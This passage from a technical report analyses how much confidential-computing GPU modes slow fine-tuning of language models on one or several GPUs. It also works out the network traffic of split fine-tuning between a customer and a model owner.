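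Wang and colleagues summarise the range as 10% to 455% slower, but they calculate the two figures differently. The 10% for ResNet-50 is added time. The 455% for GraphSAGE is the protected time as a percentage of the unprotected time, so the step took about 4.5 times as long, or roughly 350% longer.

These times may also be too high. NVIDIA had not published the details of its implementation, so Wang and colleagues built their own version from the documentation, using ordinary GPU programs to decrypt and check the incoming data. According to Tan and colleagues, the real H100 decrypts with dedicated copy hardware. The difference could be large for the two-tower network, where the check alone took 21.9 of the 51.4 ms.

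Fastrack makes three changes to this process:

- **A direct key.** Normally the processor decrypts the customer's data and encrypts it again for the GPU. Fastrack lets the customer and the GPU share a key, so the processor can pass the data along as it arrived.
- **A faster tamper check.** Each message carries a short tag that lets the GPU confirm nobody has altered the data, but the GPU has to compute the tag from start to end in order. Fastrack cuts each item into as many as 16 numbered pieces, each with its own tag, and checks them side by side. This makes the check 5 to 15 times faster.
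- **Overlapping work.** The GPU does most of the decryption work while the data is still arriving, then starts training before the tamper check finishes. It holds back the gradients until the check is done and throws them away if it fails.

Together these changes cut training time by 72.5% for GraphSAGE, 55.7% for the two-tower network and 8.8% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 then ran as fast as on an unprotected GPU, while the two-tower network was 2.7% slower and GraphSAGE was 24.2% slower. Wang and colleagues also found that Fastrack was faster on all three models than an H100 in NVIDIA's own confidential mode. However, Yang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to build such techniques into NVIDIA's system.

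ResNet-50 needs well over a thousand times as much data per millisecond of computing as a language model with billions of weights. A prepared image for ResNet-50 takes about 588 KB and about half a millisecond of GPU time, while a text of 2,048 tokens takes about 16 KB at eight bytes per token and many milliseconds of training. Fastrack would therefore do little for a LoRA job that fits in memory. Wang and colleagues did not test language models because they considered it impractical with one H100.

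### When everything fits

There appears to be no published, controlled test of LoRA on a single H100, H200 or B200 with everything in GPU memory. Recent single-GPU studies of language models, including *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), measure serving instead. Asad and Grunseid measured training, but only on eight GPUs.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training, fine-tuning and serving that pairs an H200 with an Intel enclave, but it measures only serving. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it reports a throughput overhead of 62.8% for one request at a time and 35.0% for 64 at once. These figures are probably a poor guide to fine-tuning, because the GPU does much more work between exchanges with the processor during training. Each step computes 64 new tokens when a model writes replies to 64 requests,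 whereas a training step on eight examples of 2,048 tokens computes 16,384.

An administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across their servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read what is there. In hidden-weight fine-tuning, that administrator may well work for the customer. ENCLAVEX addresses this by releasing the keys only after checking the program itself and by blocking attempts to dump the machine's memory. Schambach and colleagues measured no slowdown from these protections beyond that of confidential mode itself. Attestation of the processor and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the extra check on the program added about 15 ms. Attestation over a network may take longer, because the verifier ran on the same machine. It also skipped some checks that the pre-production system could not pass.

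For training that fits in memory, the best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained six image models on one H100. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images, so each batch contained little data. With 64 images per batch, confidential mode cut throughput by 24% on average and by 36% at worst. With 1,024 images per batch, the average drop was 7.3%.

A serving test by Asad and Grunseid allows a rough estimate of the overhead for LoRA. They ran a 9-billion-weight model on one B200, launching every kernel separately, as PyTorch normally does in training. With eight requests at once, the model produced 246 tokens per second without confidential mode and 127 with it, or about 33 and 63 ms for each pass through the model. The extra 30 ms corresponds to about 2,500 launches at 12.25 µs each. If the backward pass in training takes as many launches as the forward pass, a training step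 has about 5,000 launches, and confidential mode adds about 61 ms.

The 61 ms matters less the longer the step takes. LoRA needs about four operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so this model needs 36 billion operations per token. If the B200 sustains 600 trillion operations per second, each token takes 60 µs.

| Tokens per step | Unprotected step | Protected step, with no overlap | Loss |
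|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (one example) | 0.12 s | 0.18 s | 33% |
| 4,096 (two examples) | 0.25 s | 0.31 s | 20% |
| 16,384 (eight examples) | 0.98 s | 1.04 s | 6% |

These are close to worst cases, because launches partly overlap with computing. With eight examples, the loss could be close to zero. But LoRA adds small kernels that the serving test did not include. An H100 would probably lose less than a B200, since it computes more slowly and its launches slow down less in confidential mode.

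A LoRA job that fits on one GPU copies very little data once the weights have loaded. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which found overheads below 10% when serving a 7-billion-weight model on an H100, warns that training language models involves large data transfers. This is true of jobs that swap weights, save full checkpoints or spread the model over several GPUs.

### Making a job fit

When a job doesn't fit in GPU memory, the fix that adds the least overhead is usually a smaller batch. If the customer wants to keep the effect of a large batch, the software can process it in several parts and add up the gradients before updating the weights. Each extra part needs another round of launches, which adds up to about 61 ms on the B200 in the example above. Swapping one gigabyte of weights adds about 80 ms on the same GPU, even at the faster speed of 10 GB/s. An extra part therefore saves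 time if it avoids copying more than about three quarters of a gigabyte per step. The software can also discard activations during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. This takes more computing, which confidential mode barely slows.

Quantization, or storing the weights with fewer bits, saves more memory. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) describes QLoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the original weights at four bits and the small trained matrices at 16. This would shrink the weights of OPT-30B from 60 GB to about 15 GB, leaving 65 GB of an H100 for everything else. The rounding can make the model slightly less accurate, and the GPU has to unpack the weights before using them, which adds launches. Some QLoRA software offers a "paged" optimizer, which is best turned off because it relies on NVIDIA's automatic copying between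 main memory and the GPU.

A GPU with more memory avoids the rounding. OPT-30B at 16 bits leaves about 80 GB free on an H200, four times as much as on an H100. A B200 leaves over 120 GB free, but confidential mode slows its kernel launches more, so a job that already fits on an H200 may lose a larger share of its speed on a B200. Full fine-tuning of OPT-30B needs more memory than any of the three has, so it would have to run on several GPUs or keep swapping data in and out of GPU memory.

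## Fine-tuning across several confidential GPUs

Spreading a job over several GPUs keeps its weights out of slow main memory, but the GPUs must then exchange data at every training step, and confidential mode slows each exchange. Published slowdowns for whole training steps range from 1.11× to 81.8×. The 81.8× figure comes from a test that emulated the encryption in software and gave each GPU one sentence at a time. On real eight-GPU machines, the largest slowdown reported below is 1.48×.

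### Dividing a model among GPUs

The data the GPUs exchange depends on how the training software divides the work. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and trains on different examples. The copies would become different if each GPU applied only its own gradients, so the GPUs sum their gradients before the optimizer runs. The whole model, its gradients and the optimizer state must fit in each GPU's memory.

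Larger models have to be sharded, with each GPU storing a slice of every layer. According to Hugging Face's guide *Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B using PyTorch FSDP*, the GPUs collect the complete weights for a group of layers from one another just before running it, then discard the borrowed slices. They collect the weights again in the backward pass, then add up the gradients so that each GPU can update its own slice.

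Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into fixed parts, one per GPU, and the GPUs add up their partial results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU several whole layers, and each GPU passes its activations on to the next.

| Way of dividing the model | What crosses between GPUs in full fine-tuning | What crosses with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All gradients | Under 1% as much |
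| Sharding | All weights twice, all gradients once | All weights twice |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results at every layer, in both passes | About the same |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients, where one GPU's layers end | The same |

LoRA needs little communication under data parallelism because its gradients are small. In the other arrangements, most of the traffic is weights or activations, which LoRA still needs.

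### Ring all-reduce

Lee and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's library for exchanges between GPUs normally adds up gradients in a ring. Each GPU sends data only to one neighbour and receives data only from the other. Suppose three GPUs have three gradients each and all of them need the three totals, 12, 15 and 18.

| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
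| After step 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After step 2 | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After step 3 | 12, 15, 12 | 5, 15, 18 | 12, 13, 18 |
| After step 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

In step 1, GPU 1 sends its first number to GPU 2, GPU 2 sends its second to GPU 3, and GPU 3 sends its third to GPU 1. Each receiver adds the number to its own corresponding number. In step 2, each GPU passes on its new sum, and the receiver adds it to its own number, so each GPU then holds one complete total. In steps 3 and 4, the GPUs pass the complete totals round the ring, and each receiver overwrites its old number. In a real job, each "number" is a large block of gradients, often many megabytes.

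With n GPUs, adding the blocks takes n − 1 steps and sharing the totals takes another n − 1. In a confidential ring, each GPU encrypts the block it sends and decrypts the block it receives at every step. It does this even when passing along a finished total, because it has to decrypt the block and encrypt it again for the next neighbour. One all-reduce therefore requires 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU, and a training step with k all-reduces requires 4k(n − 1).

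PyTorch collects gradients into "buckets" during the backward pass and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. This makes k large, but it lets the GPU keep computing while the data travels. Without encryption, this works well. Lee and colleagues found that the traffic took at most 2.6% of a training step for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. With encryption, the model's 142 all-reduces per step require 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 cryptographic operations on four GPUs. ResNet-50, a much smaller image model, needs five all-reduces, or 60 operations.

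Counting operations exaggerates the effect of adding GPUs, because the blocks get smaller as the ring gets longer. Going from two GPUs to eight multiplies the operations per all-reduce by seven, from 4 to 28, but each operation handles an eighth of the bucket instead of half. Each GPU therefore encrypts and decrypts only 1.75 times as much data. How much overhead a longer ring adds depends on whether the hardware's encryption and decryption time grows mainly with the number of operations or the number of bytes.

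### The 41-fold slowdown

Lee and colleagues trained six models with data parallelism and updated every weight. The batch size per GPU was 1,024 images for the two ResNet models, 128 texts for the two BERT models, and one sentence for GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. They attributed the single-sentence batches to limited GPU memory.

NVIDIA had not released drivers that would let several GPUs train inside one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers wrote their own encryption as ordinary GPU programs. For the tamper check, they used Fastrack's method, which checks up to 65,536 numbered pieces in parallel.

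On two GPUs, the slowdown ranged from 1.97× for ResNet-50 to 16.8× for GPT-2 Large. On four, it ranged from 3.29× to about 42×, with GPT-2 XL at 41.6×. On eight, GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long, so encryption accounted for nearly 99% of the step. The reported four-GPU average of 8.68× is probably a geometric mean, because both GPT-2 models were above 41× and the other four were at least 3.29×, which would make the arithmetic mean at least 16×.

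Lee and colleagues checked the emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the training times matched to within 16% for the ResNet models and about 1.3% for the language models. Because a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with others, this check tested encryption between the processor and the GPU but not the GPU-to-GPU encryption that caused nearly all of the slowdown.

A rough calculation suggests that the emulated encryption was far too slow. The unprotected steps took at least 0.2 seconds each, so a 41.6× slowdown adds at least 8 seconds per step. Spread over 1,704 operations, that is almost 5 milliseconds each for blocks of about 11 MB, so the encryption ran at roughly 2.3 GB/s or less. Asad and Grunseid measured an encrypted all-reduce on real B200s at 156 GB/s.

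Speeds measured on real hardware suggest an overhead far below 41× for the same traffic. Sending GPT-2 XL's roughly 6 GB of gradients per training step at 156 GB/s instead of the unprotected 185 GB/s adds about 6 milliseconds. A fixed delay of 12 µs for each of the six steps in each of the 142 all-reduces would add another 10 milliseconds. The total is 16 milliseconds, about 8% of a 0.2-second training step. This estimate leaves out the slower kernel launches.

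Customers also could not buy this setup at the time. NVIDIA's protected mode for groups of H100s leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, so Blackwell is closer to the setup Lee and colleagues assumed.

### Sending gradients in larger batches

Lee and colleagues reduced the overhead by enlarging the buckets so that GPT-2 XL needed fewer all-reduces, which shows that the overhead depends on their number. The last column below gives the number of exchanges multiplied by the overhead of each.

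| Size of each all-reduce | Number per step | Encryption cost of each | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

In this emulation, an exchange ten times the size takes only 1.6 times as long to encrypt. The encryption time depends mostly on the number of operations, which is why it tripled when the researchers went from two GPUs to four. Above about 430 MB, the GPU runs out of parallel capacity and the time starts to increase with the size of the exchange.

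The 430 MB row looks odd. Nine exchanges of that size add up to 3.9 GB, but the model has about 6 GB of gradients to send. Sending them all would take fourteen exchanges and bring the total to about 22, which is no better than the largest size.

With 430 MB buckets, the slowdown fell to 1.62× on two GPUs and 3.03× on four. The four-GPU figure doesn't match Lee and colleagues' statement that the change made the protected run 7.31 times faster, since dividing the 41.6× slowdown by 7.31 gives 5.7×. By either figure, this one PyTorch setting removed most of the overhead, so it is worth trying for anyone training with data parallelism on confidential GPUs. It does little for LoRA, because LoRA's gradients for a model of this size would fill only one or two default buckets.

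NVIDIA's library can pass gradients up and down a tree instead of around a ring, but the GPUs in the middle of the tree must decrypt data from two others and encrypt the result for a third. The ring was better in the emulation, where the tree made the whole run take 1.81 times as long.

Sharding did much better. When Lee and colleagues sharded GPT-2 XL over two GPUs, the slowdown was only 21%, probably because each step needed five large exchanges (three to collect weights and two to add gradients) instead of 142 small ones. They attribute the improvement to sharding exchanging less data. That seems unlikely, because collecting the weights for the forward pass and then adding up all the gradients already takes as much traffic as a two-GPU all-reduce.

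### Results from real eight-GPU machines

Verma and Drean ran fine-tuning jobs on eight H200s and on eight B300s, inside a confidential virtual machine with 128 virtual processors. They used recipes (ready-made configuration files) from NeMo AutoModel, NVIDIA's open training software. In most cases they took the median speed over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up, with one run per mode.

Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's models on eight B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models. One is an ordinary dense model with 41 billion weights, split across the GPUs by tensor parallelism. The other is a mixture of experts with about 43 billion weights, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs send tokens back and forth.

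| Test | Job | Throughput loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean, 8×H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32.3% | 1.48× |
| Verma and Drean, 8×H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 1.22× |
| Verma and Drean, 8×B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 29.7% | 1.42× |
| Verma and Drean, 8×B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 1.27× |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8×B200 | Dense 41B, 16-bit numbers | 11.7% | 1.13× |
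| Asad and Grunseid, 8×B200 | Dense 41B, 8-bit numbers | 19.4% | 1.24× |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8×B200 | Mixture of experts, 43B | 10.0% | 1.11× |

The H200 and B300 rows use different models, so they do not show which GPU generation is better for fine-tuning. One run per mode is also weak evidence for a difference of two or three percentage points. Verma and Drean do not say whether they rebooted between runs, which Asad and Grunseid found necessary. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is much larger than two or three points and appears on both machines.

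Differences in step length probably explain much of the gap between the two groups. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took 13.95 seconds per step without protection and 15.8 seconds with it. Even if each step involved 20,000 kernel launches and each launch took 31 µs longer (the largest increase they measured), the delay would add only about 0.6 seconds, or 4%. The same delay would lengthen a one-second step by 62%. Verma and Drean do not give their step times.

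How well a job is tuned also affects its overhead. Asad and Grunseid label their mixture-of-experts job "tuned" and sought the best achievable result, while Verma and Drean used public recipes that NVIDIA had not written for confidential mode. A customer who starts from a standard recipe will probably see results closer to Verma and Drean's. Their figures are also easier to check, because anyone with the hardware can run the same recipes, whereas Asad and Grunseid's models are private.

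Encrypted traffic between GPUs probably does not explain all of the training overhead that Asad and Grunseid attribute to it. In their own bandwidth test, an all-reduce on four B200s took about 19% longer with encryption. At that rate, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of each training step exchanging data for the whole step to take 13% longer. That is possible with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, but it is a high share. The loss of in-switch reduction and the slower launches may well account for some of the overhead.

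In their 8-bit test, confidential mode lengthened the training step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. It added 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.85 seconds in 16-bit with the same model on the same machine. Lower precision normally speeds up training, but the unprotected 8-bit step took slightly longer than the 16-bit one. This contradicts Asad and Grunseid's explanation that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so that traffic takes up a larger share of it.

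One possible cause is that the GPUs have to synchronize the scaling factors that keep 8-bit numbers accurate, which can require many extra small exchanges, each with a fixed delay. Whatever the cause, the advice to stay with 16-bit numbers in confidential mode looks sound.

### Why LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning

LoRA had the larger relative slowdown in both of Verma and Drean's comparisons, even though its small gradients leave less data to exchange. Verma and Drean attribute this to a fairly fixed overhead on each step, which takes up a larger share of the time when the step does less arithmetic.

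Comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA tests this explanation. Full fine-tuning needs about six operations per weight for each token, against LoRA's four, because it also computes gradients for the original weights. If confidential mode adds the same amount of time to both, the percentage increase in time should be two thirds as large for full fine-tuning. LoRA on Llama took 42% longer in confidential mode, so full fine-tuning should take 28% longer, a 22% loss of throughput. The measured loss was 21.0%. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts a 24% loss, but the measured loss was 18.0%. The explanation therefore fits Llama very well and Gemma only roughly. The two Gemma recipes may differ in other ways, such as batch size.

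How the recipes divide the model among GPUs determines what the overhead includes. NVIDIA's guide to full fine-tuning of Gemma 4 31B with the same software shards the model over eight GPUs, each processing one example at a time. NVIDIA lists the Gemma 4 recipes that add tensor parallelism as separate files from the ones Verma and Drean name, so theirs probably rely on sharding alone. For Llama, the closest match is a LoRA benchmark in NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, which divides Llama 3 70B over eight H100s by combining sharding with tensor parallelism. In each case, LoRA would still move large amounts of data between GPUs.

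Llama 3.3 70B has 140 GB of weights at two bytes each. When they are sharded over eight GPUs, each GPU stores an eighth and has to collect the other 122.5 GB for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, or 245 GB per step for LoRA. Full fine-tuning also has to exchange 122.5 GB of gradients. LoRA therefore has two thirds of the traffic of full fine-tuning, and two thirds of the arithmetic. Encryption that slows each byte by the same percentage would then slow both kinds of training about equally. Only costs that are the same for both, mainly kernel launches and the fixed delay on each exchange, can make LoRA's percentage overhead higher. This supports Verma and Drean, and means that the small size of LoRA's gradients has little effect on the overhead.

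By a rough estimate, the time confidential mode adds to launches would explain about half the loss if a step took one second, and nearly all of it if a step took half a second. On a B300, confidential mode adds about 19 µs to each launch, so adding 0.42 seconds to a one-second step would take about 23,000 launches. A LoRA step on a 9-billion-weight model needs perhaps 5,000, by the single-GPU estimate above. Llama 70B has more layers and might need two or three times as many, or 10,000 to 15,000.

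Training steps are quite likely to be short. The name of the Llama recipe shows that it trains on SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. NVIDIA's guide for Gemma, which trains on one receipt per GPU at a time, reports about 440 tokens per second on each GPU. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, LoRA on Qwen2.5 32B, which is almost the same size, reaches 2,250 tokens per second per GPU with full sequences of 4,096 tokens. The guide does not name its GPU, and full fine-tuning needs more arithmetic than LoRA, but a fivefold gap suggests that GPUs working on single short examples spend much of their time on non-arithmetic work, which is the part that confidential mode slows.

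A customer could avoid most of the GPU-to-GPU traffic by giving each GPU a complete copy of the model. Gemma 4 31B takes 62 GB at two bytes per weight and would fit on an H200 with more than half the memory to spare. Llama 3.3 70B would fit on a B300, which has 288 GB. The GPUs would then exchange only the LoRA gradients, which for Gemma are well under 1 GB and take a few milliseconds to send even when encrypted. The launch overhead would remain, so larger batches would still help.

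Accumulating gradients over several batches before each update also cuts the traffic in this arrangement. It doesn't cut the weight traffic in a sharded model, because the GPUs have to collect the weights for every batch.

Full copies also keep the model owner's weights off Hopper's unencrypted links, because each GPU loads them over the encrypted path from the processor.

### More than one machine

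None of the three groups trained across several machines in confidential mode. Lee and colleagues predict that encryption on the CPUs would become the main bottleneck, since traffic between machines has to detour through them.

On this indirect route, the sending GPU encrypts the data for its CPU, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The receiving CPU decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU, which decrypts it. One transfer therefore takes six cryptographic operations, four of them on CPUs.

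The effect on a job depends almost entirely on how much data has to cross the encrypted path. Suppose two machines each hold a complete copy of a 70-billion-weight model, split across eight GPUs, and have to add up their gradients after each step. In full fine-tuning the gradients total 140 GB, so each GPU sends and receives 17.5 GB over its network path. The table assumes one 400-gigabit network card per GPU and uses the two copy speeds that Asad and Grunseid report for the encrypted path.

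| Exchange between two machines, per step | Direct, 50 GB/s | Encrypted path, 10 GB/s | Encrypted path, 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 17.5 GB per GPU | 0.35 s | 1.75 s | 5 s |
| LoRA, 0.175 GB per GPU | 3.5 ms | 18 ms | 50 ms |

NVIDIA reports that the LoRA benchmark on Llama 3 70B takes 8.32 seconds per step on two machines without protection, with 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens. LoRA's 18 milliseconds are about 0.2% of that, so a second machine would be a reasonable way to speed up a confidential LoRA job. Full fine-tuning would lose much of the speedup from a second machine unless the steps were very long.

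LoRA loses this advantage if the model is too big for one machine and the software shards it across two. Each machine then lacks half of the weights and has to fetch them in both the forward and backward passes of every batch. For a 70-billion-weight model, that would be 70 GB per pass and 140 GB per batch, the same volume as the gradients in full fine-tuning.

Pipeline parallelism is the better choice here, with the first half of the layers on one machine and the second half on the other. Llama 3 70B passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next, so 32,768 tokens at two bytes per number make about 0.54 GB in each direction, which takes about 54 milliseconds at 10 GB/s. Pipelines have their own inefficiencies, such as the second machine waiting for the first unless the software staggers several small batches, but few of them get worse in confidential mode.

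### Kimi K2 Thinking in enclaves

Workshop Labs has applied confidential training to a much larger model than any in the tests above. Its system, Silo, runs post-training inside enclaves for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot with about a trillion weights. Post-training is all the training after a model's initial training on general text, including fine-tuning.

Tinfoil (2026) supplies the multi-GPU enclaves and reports that Workshop Labs' customers send sensitive data to fine-tune leading open models. Silo therefore hides the customer's data but starts from public weights. The hardware encrypts the same traffic whichever party it is keeping out, so a model owner with hidden weights would face much the same overhead. Verma and Drean mention measuring that overhead with Workshop Labs on several Hopper GPUs, but they publish training figures only for Gemma and Llama.

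At four bits per weight, Kimi K2 Thinking takes up about 500 GB. LoRA can therefore run on one machine with eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so no traffic has to take the slow path through the network.

Kimi K2 is also a mixture of experts, and it uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token. A step therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as with a dense model of Gemma's size, but the GPUs also have to send tokens to the right experts and back. With short batches, the loss could easily reach the 32% that Verma and Drean found for Gemma. With long batches and careful tuning, it might come closer to the 10% that Asad and Grunseid measured on their own mixture of experts.

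Full fine-tuning of the same model needs about 8,000 GB at eight bytes per weight, before counting activations. That requires at least eight machines with eight H200s each, and the gradients would have to go through the processors at every step.

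## What split fine-tuning sends over the network

The overhead of split fine-tuning comes from the slow network between the customer and the model owner. A 1 Gbit/s internet line carries 0.125 GB/s, while the encrypted path into a B200 GPU carries about 10 GB/s at best. The owner's middle layers are never sent over the network, and the amount of data that is sent is easy to calculate in advance.

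### One training step with two cut layers

A language model starts with an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with an output layer, which turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. Between them is a stack of layers that all have the same shape. With two cut layers, the customer runs both ends of the model and the owner runs the middle. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* calls the three parts A, B and C. A is the embedding table and layers 1 to k, B is layers k + 1 to m, and C is the remaining layers and the output layer.

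The customer begins a step by running a batch of text through A and sending the resulting activations to the owner. The owner runs them through B and returns the result. The customer runs that through C and compares the predictions with the actual text to get the error. The customer then runs the backward pass through C and sends the owner the gradient for the activations the owner returned. The owner continues the backward pass through B and returns the gradient for the activations the customer first sent. The customer uses it to finish the backward pass through A.

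In symbols, x is the text, y is the same text shifted by one token, u and v are the activations at the two cuts, and E is the error:

u = A(x), v = B(u), E = error(C(v), y)

∂E/∂u = (∂v/∂u)ᵀ · ∂E/∂v

The customer can calculate ∂E/∂v without knowing anything about B. The owner can turn it into ∂E/∂u without receiving x, y or the customer's layers, because ∂v/∂u depends only on B and u.

| Crossing | From | To | What travels |
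|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Owner | Activations u, after the first layers |
| 2 | Owner | Customer | Activations v, after the middle layers |
| 3 | Customer | Owner | Gradient ∂E/∂v |
| 4 | Owner | Customer | Gradient ∂E/∂u |

The four crossings make two round trips. All four are the same size, because a gradient contains one number for each activation.

The two sides normally take turns, so the owner's GPUs sit idle while data travels and while the customer computes. An owner can run other customers' jobs during that time. Liu and colleagues describe Menos, a system that keeps one copy of the original weights on the GPU for several customers and gives each customer separate LoRA adapters (the small trained matrices).

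Each side usually trains adapters for the layers it runs. In *SplitCom*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave each customer the first three and last three layers of GPT-2 models. After training, the customer has the adapters for those six layers and the owner has the adapters for the rest, so using the tuned model takes both of them.

Other arrangements train only the parts that the customer runs. PrivPair, proposed in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, trains only A and C, which was enough in tests to adapt a model to new tasks. The customer regularly sends the updated A and C to the owner, who ends up with a complete tuned model. In Petals, described in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), volunteers' machines run the layers of an open model while the user holds the embedding table and all the learned prompts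 or adapters. A customer who wants the owner to end up with nothing learned from its data should keep the trained parts, as in Petals, though the gradients still have to travel through the owner's layers to reach any trainable parts at the start of the model.

Liu and colleagues note that split training with one customer and one owner is mathematically equivalent to training the same model in one place, so splitting the model should not make the result worse. Much of the research on split fine-tuning covers many customers training one shared model, where merging their updates causes errors. Those errors do not affect a single customer fine-tuning a hidden-weight model.

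### Variants with fewer crossings

Activations must cross every cut in the forward pass, but a gradient must cross a cut in the backward pass only if something before that cut is being trained. Most of the lower-overhead variants use this rule.

The simplest form of split fine-tuning cuts the model once. In *SplitLoRA* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the customer runs the first layers and sends the owner the activations and the labels (the correct answers). The owner runs the remaining layers, calculates the error and returns one gradient. Data crosses the network twice, in one round trip, which is half the traffic of two cuts.

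In ordinary language-model training the labels are the text itself, so the owner receives nearly the whole document in readable form. One cut is easier to justify when the answer is a category. If a bank trains a model to sort complaints, the labels would reveal that a complaint was about card fraud, for example, but not its wording. The activations could still reveal the wording.

*Just Talk Once* (2026) tries to keep the labels private without the second cut. The customer sends a "target embedding" computed from the correct tokens, and the owner trains against it without having to return its outputs at every step. The method assumes that the owner cannot see the customer's embedding table or output layer. In hidden-weight fine-tuning, the owner made both, so it could probably match many of the target embeddings to tokens.

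Freezing the customer's first layers removes crossing 4, because nothing before the first cut needs a gradient. The customer also skips the backward pass through those layers. *SplitFrozen* (2025) does this with one cut. The customer runs one to three frozen layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 forward only, and the owner does all the LoRA training. According to Liu and colleagues, StreamSL goes further and lets the customer send successive batches without waiting for a reply. Both systems expose the labels. With two cuts, the labels stay with the customer, and freezing the first layers leaves three crossings.

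Freezing reduces the number of crossings only if everything before the cut is frozen. *SFPrompt* (2024) freezes the customer's first layers but trains a prompt, a short list of learned numbers placed in front of the text. Training the prompt requires a gradient, so all four crossings remain.

A customer could also freeze both A and B and train only C. The owner would then run the middle layers forward and never receive a gradient. Because frozen layers always give the same output for the same input, the customer could store the returned activations and make further passes over the data without using the network. However, only the last few layers would adapt, which may not be enough for a demanding task.

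### Calculating the traffic

The traffic depends on the model's hidden width, which is how many numbers one layer passes to the next for each token:

bytes per token = hidden width × bytes per number × crossings

Llama 3 70B has a hidden width of 8,192. At two bytes per number and four crossings, each token generates 8,192 × 2 × 4 = 65,536 bytes of traffic, or 65.5 KB. A token is only a few letters long, so the traffic is more than ten thousand times the size of the text.

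A job with ten million training tokens sends 655 GB, which takes about 14.6 hours at 100 Mbit/s or 1.5 hours at 1 Gbit/s. Each token is counted again on every pass, so a dataset of 2.5 million tokens reaches ten million after four passes.

| Variant, Llama 3 70B | Crossings | Traffic per token | Ten million tokens at 1 Gbit/s | Does the owner receive the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cuts, training on both sides | 4 | 65.5 KB | 87 minutes | No |
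| Two cuts, first layers frozen | 3 | 49.2 KB | 66 minutes | No |
| Two cuts, only the last layers train | 2 | 32.8 KB | 44 minutes, first pass only if stored | No |
| One cut | 2 | 32.8 KB | 44 minutes | Yes |
| One cut, first layers frozen | 1 | 16.4 KB | 22 minutes | Yes |

Real traffic can be larger than these figures for two reasons. First, software may store weights at two bytes per number but calculate and send activations at four, which doubles the traffic. *SplitCom*, for instance, used half precision only for the weights. Second, the token count includes padding, the blank tokens that bring short examples up to a common length. Li and colleagues padded or cut their examples to 512 tokens. Unless the software strips the padding first, a 50-token example padded to 512 sends about ten times as much data as it needs to.

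LoRA and full fine-tuning send the same amount, because the activations and gradients at the cuts are the same size whichever weights are trained. *HSplitLoRA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight Llama model needed more than 100 times the communication of LoRA, but that total includes sending each customer's updated weights to a server that merges them. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so it sends far more in this step, which a single customer doesn't need. In *SplitLite* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), activations and gradients made up most of the traffic even when six customers merged their LoRA adapters.

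### Bandwidth matters more than latency

A network can slow training in two ways. Bandwidth limits how many bytes can cross per second, and latency delays each message. Engineers usually describe latency by round-trip time, which might be 50 milliseconds between a customer and a data centre in another part of the country.

With 8,192 tokens per step, ten million tokens take about 1,220 steps. Each step has two round trips, or 0.1 seconds of waiting, so the waiting adds up to about two minutes over the whole job. Sending the data takes 87 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Even if each round trip took 200 milliseconds, as it might between continents, the waiting would total eight minutes.

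Latency adds relatively little time here because every message is large. One crossing carries 134 MB, which takes over a second to send at 1 Gbit/s. Latency matters more when steps are short or the connection is very fast. With a 50-millisecond round trip, latency equals sending time at about 190 tokens per step on a 1 Gbit/s connection, and at about 1,900 tokens on a 10 Gbit/s connection. Generating text across a split sends one token at a time, so latency takes up most of the communication time.

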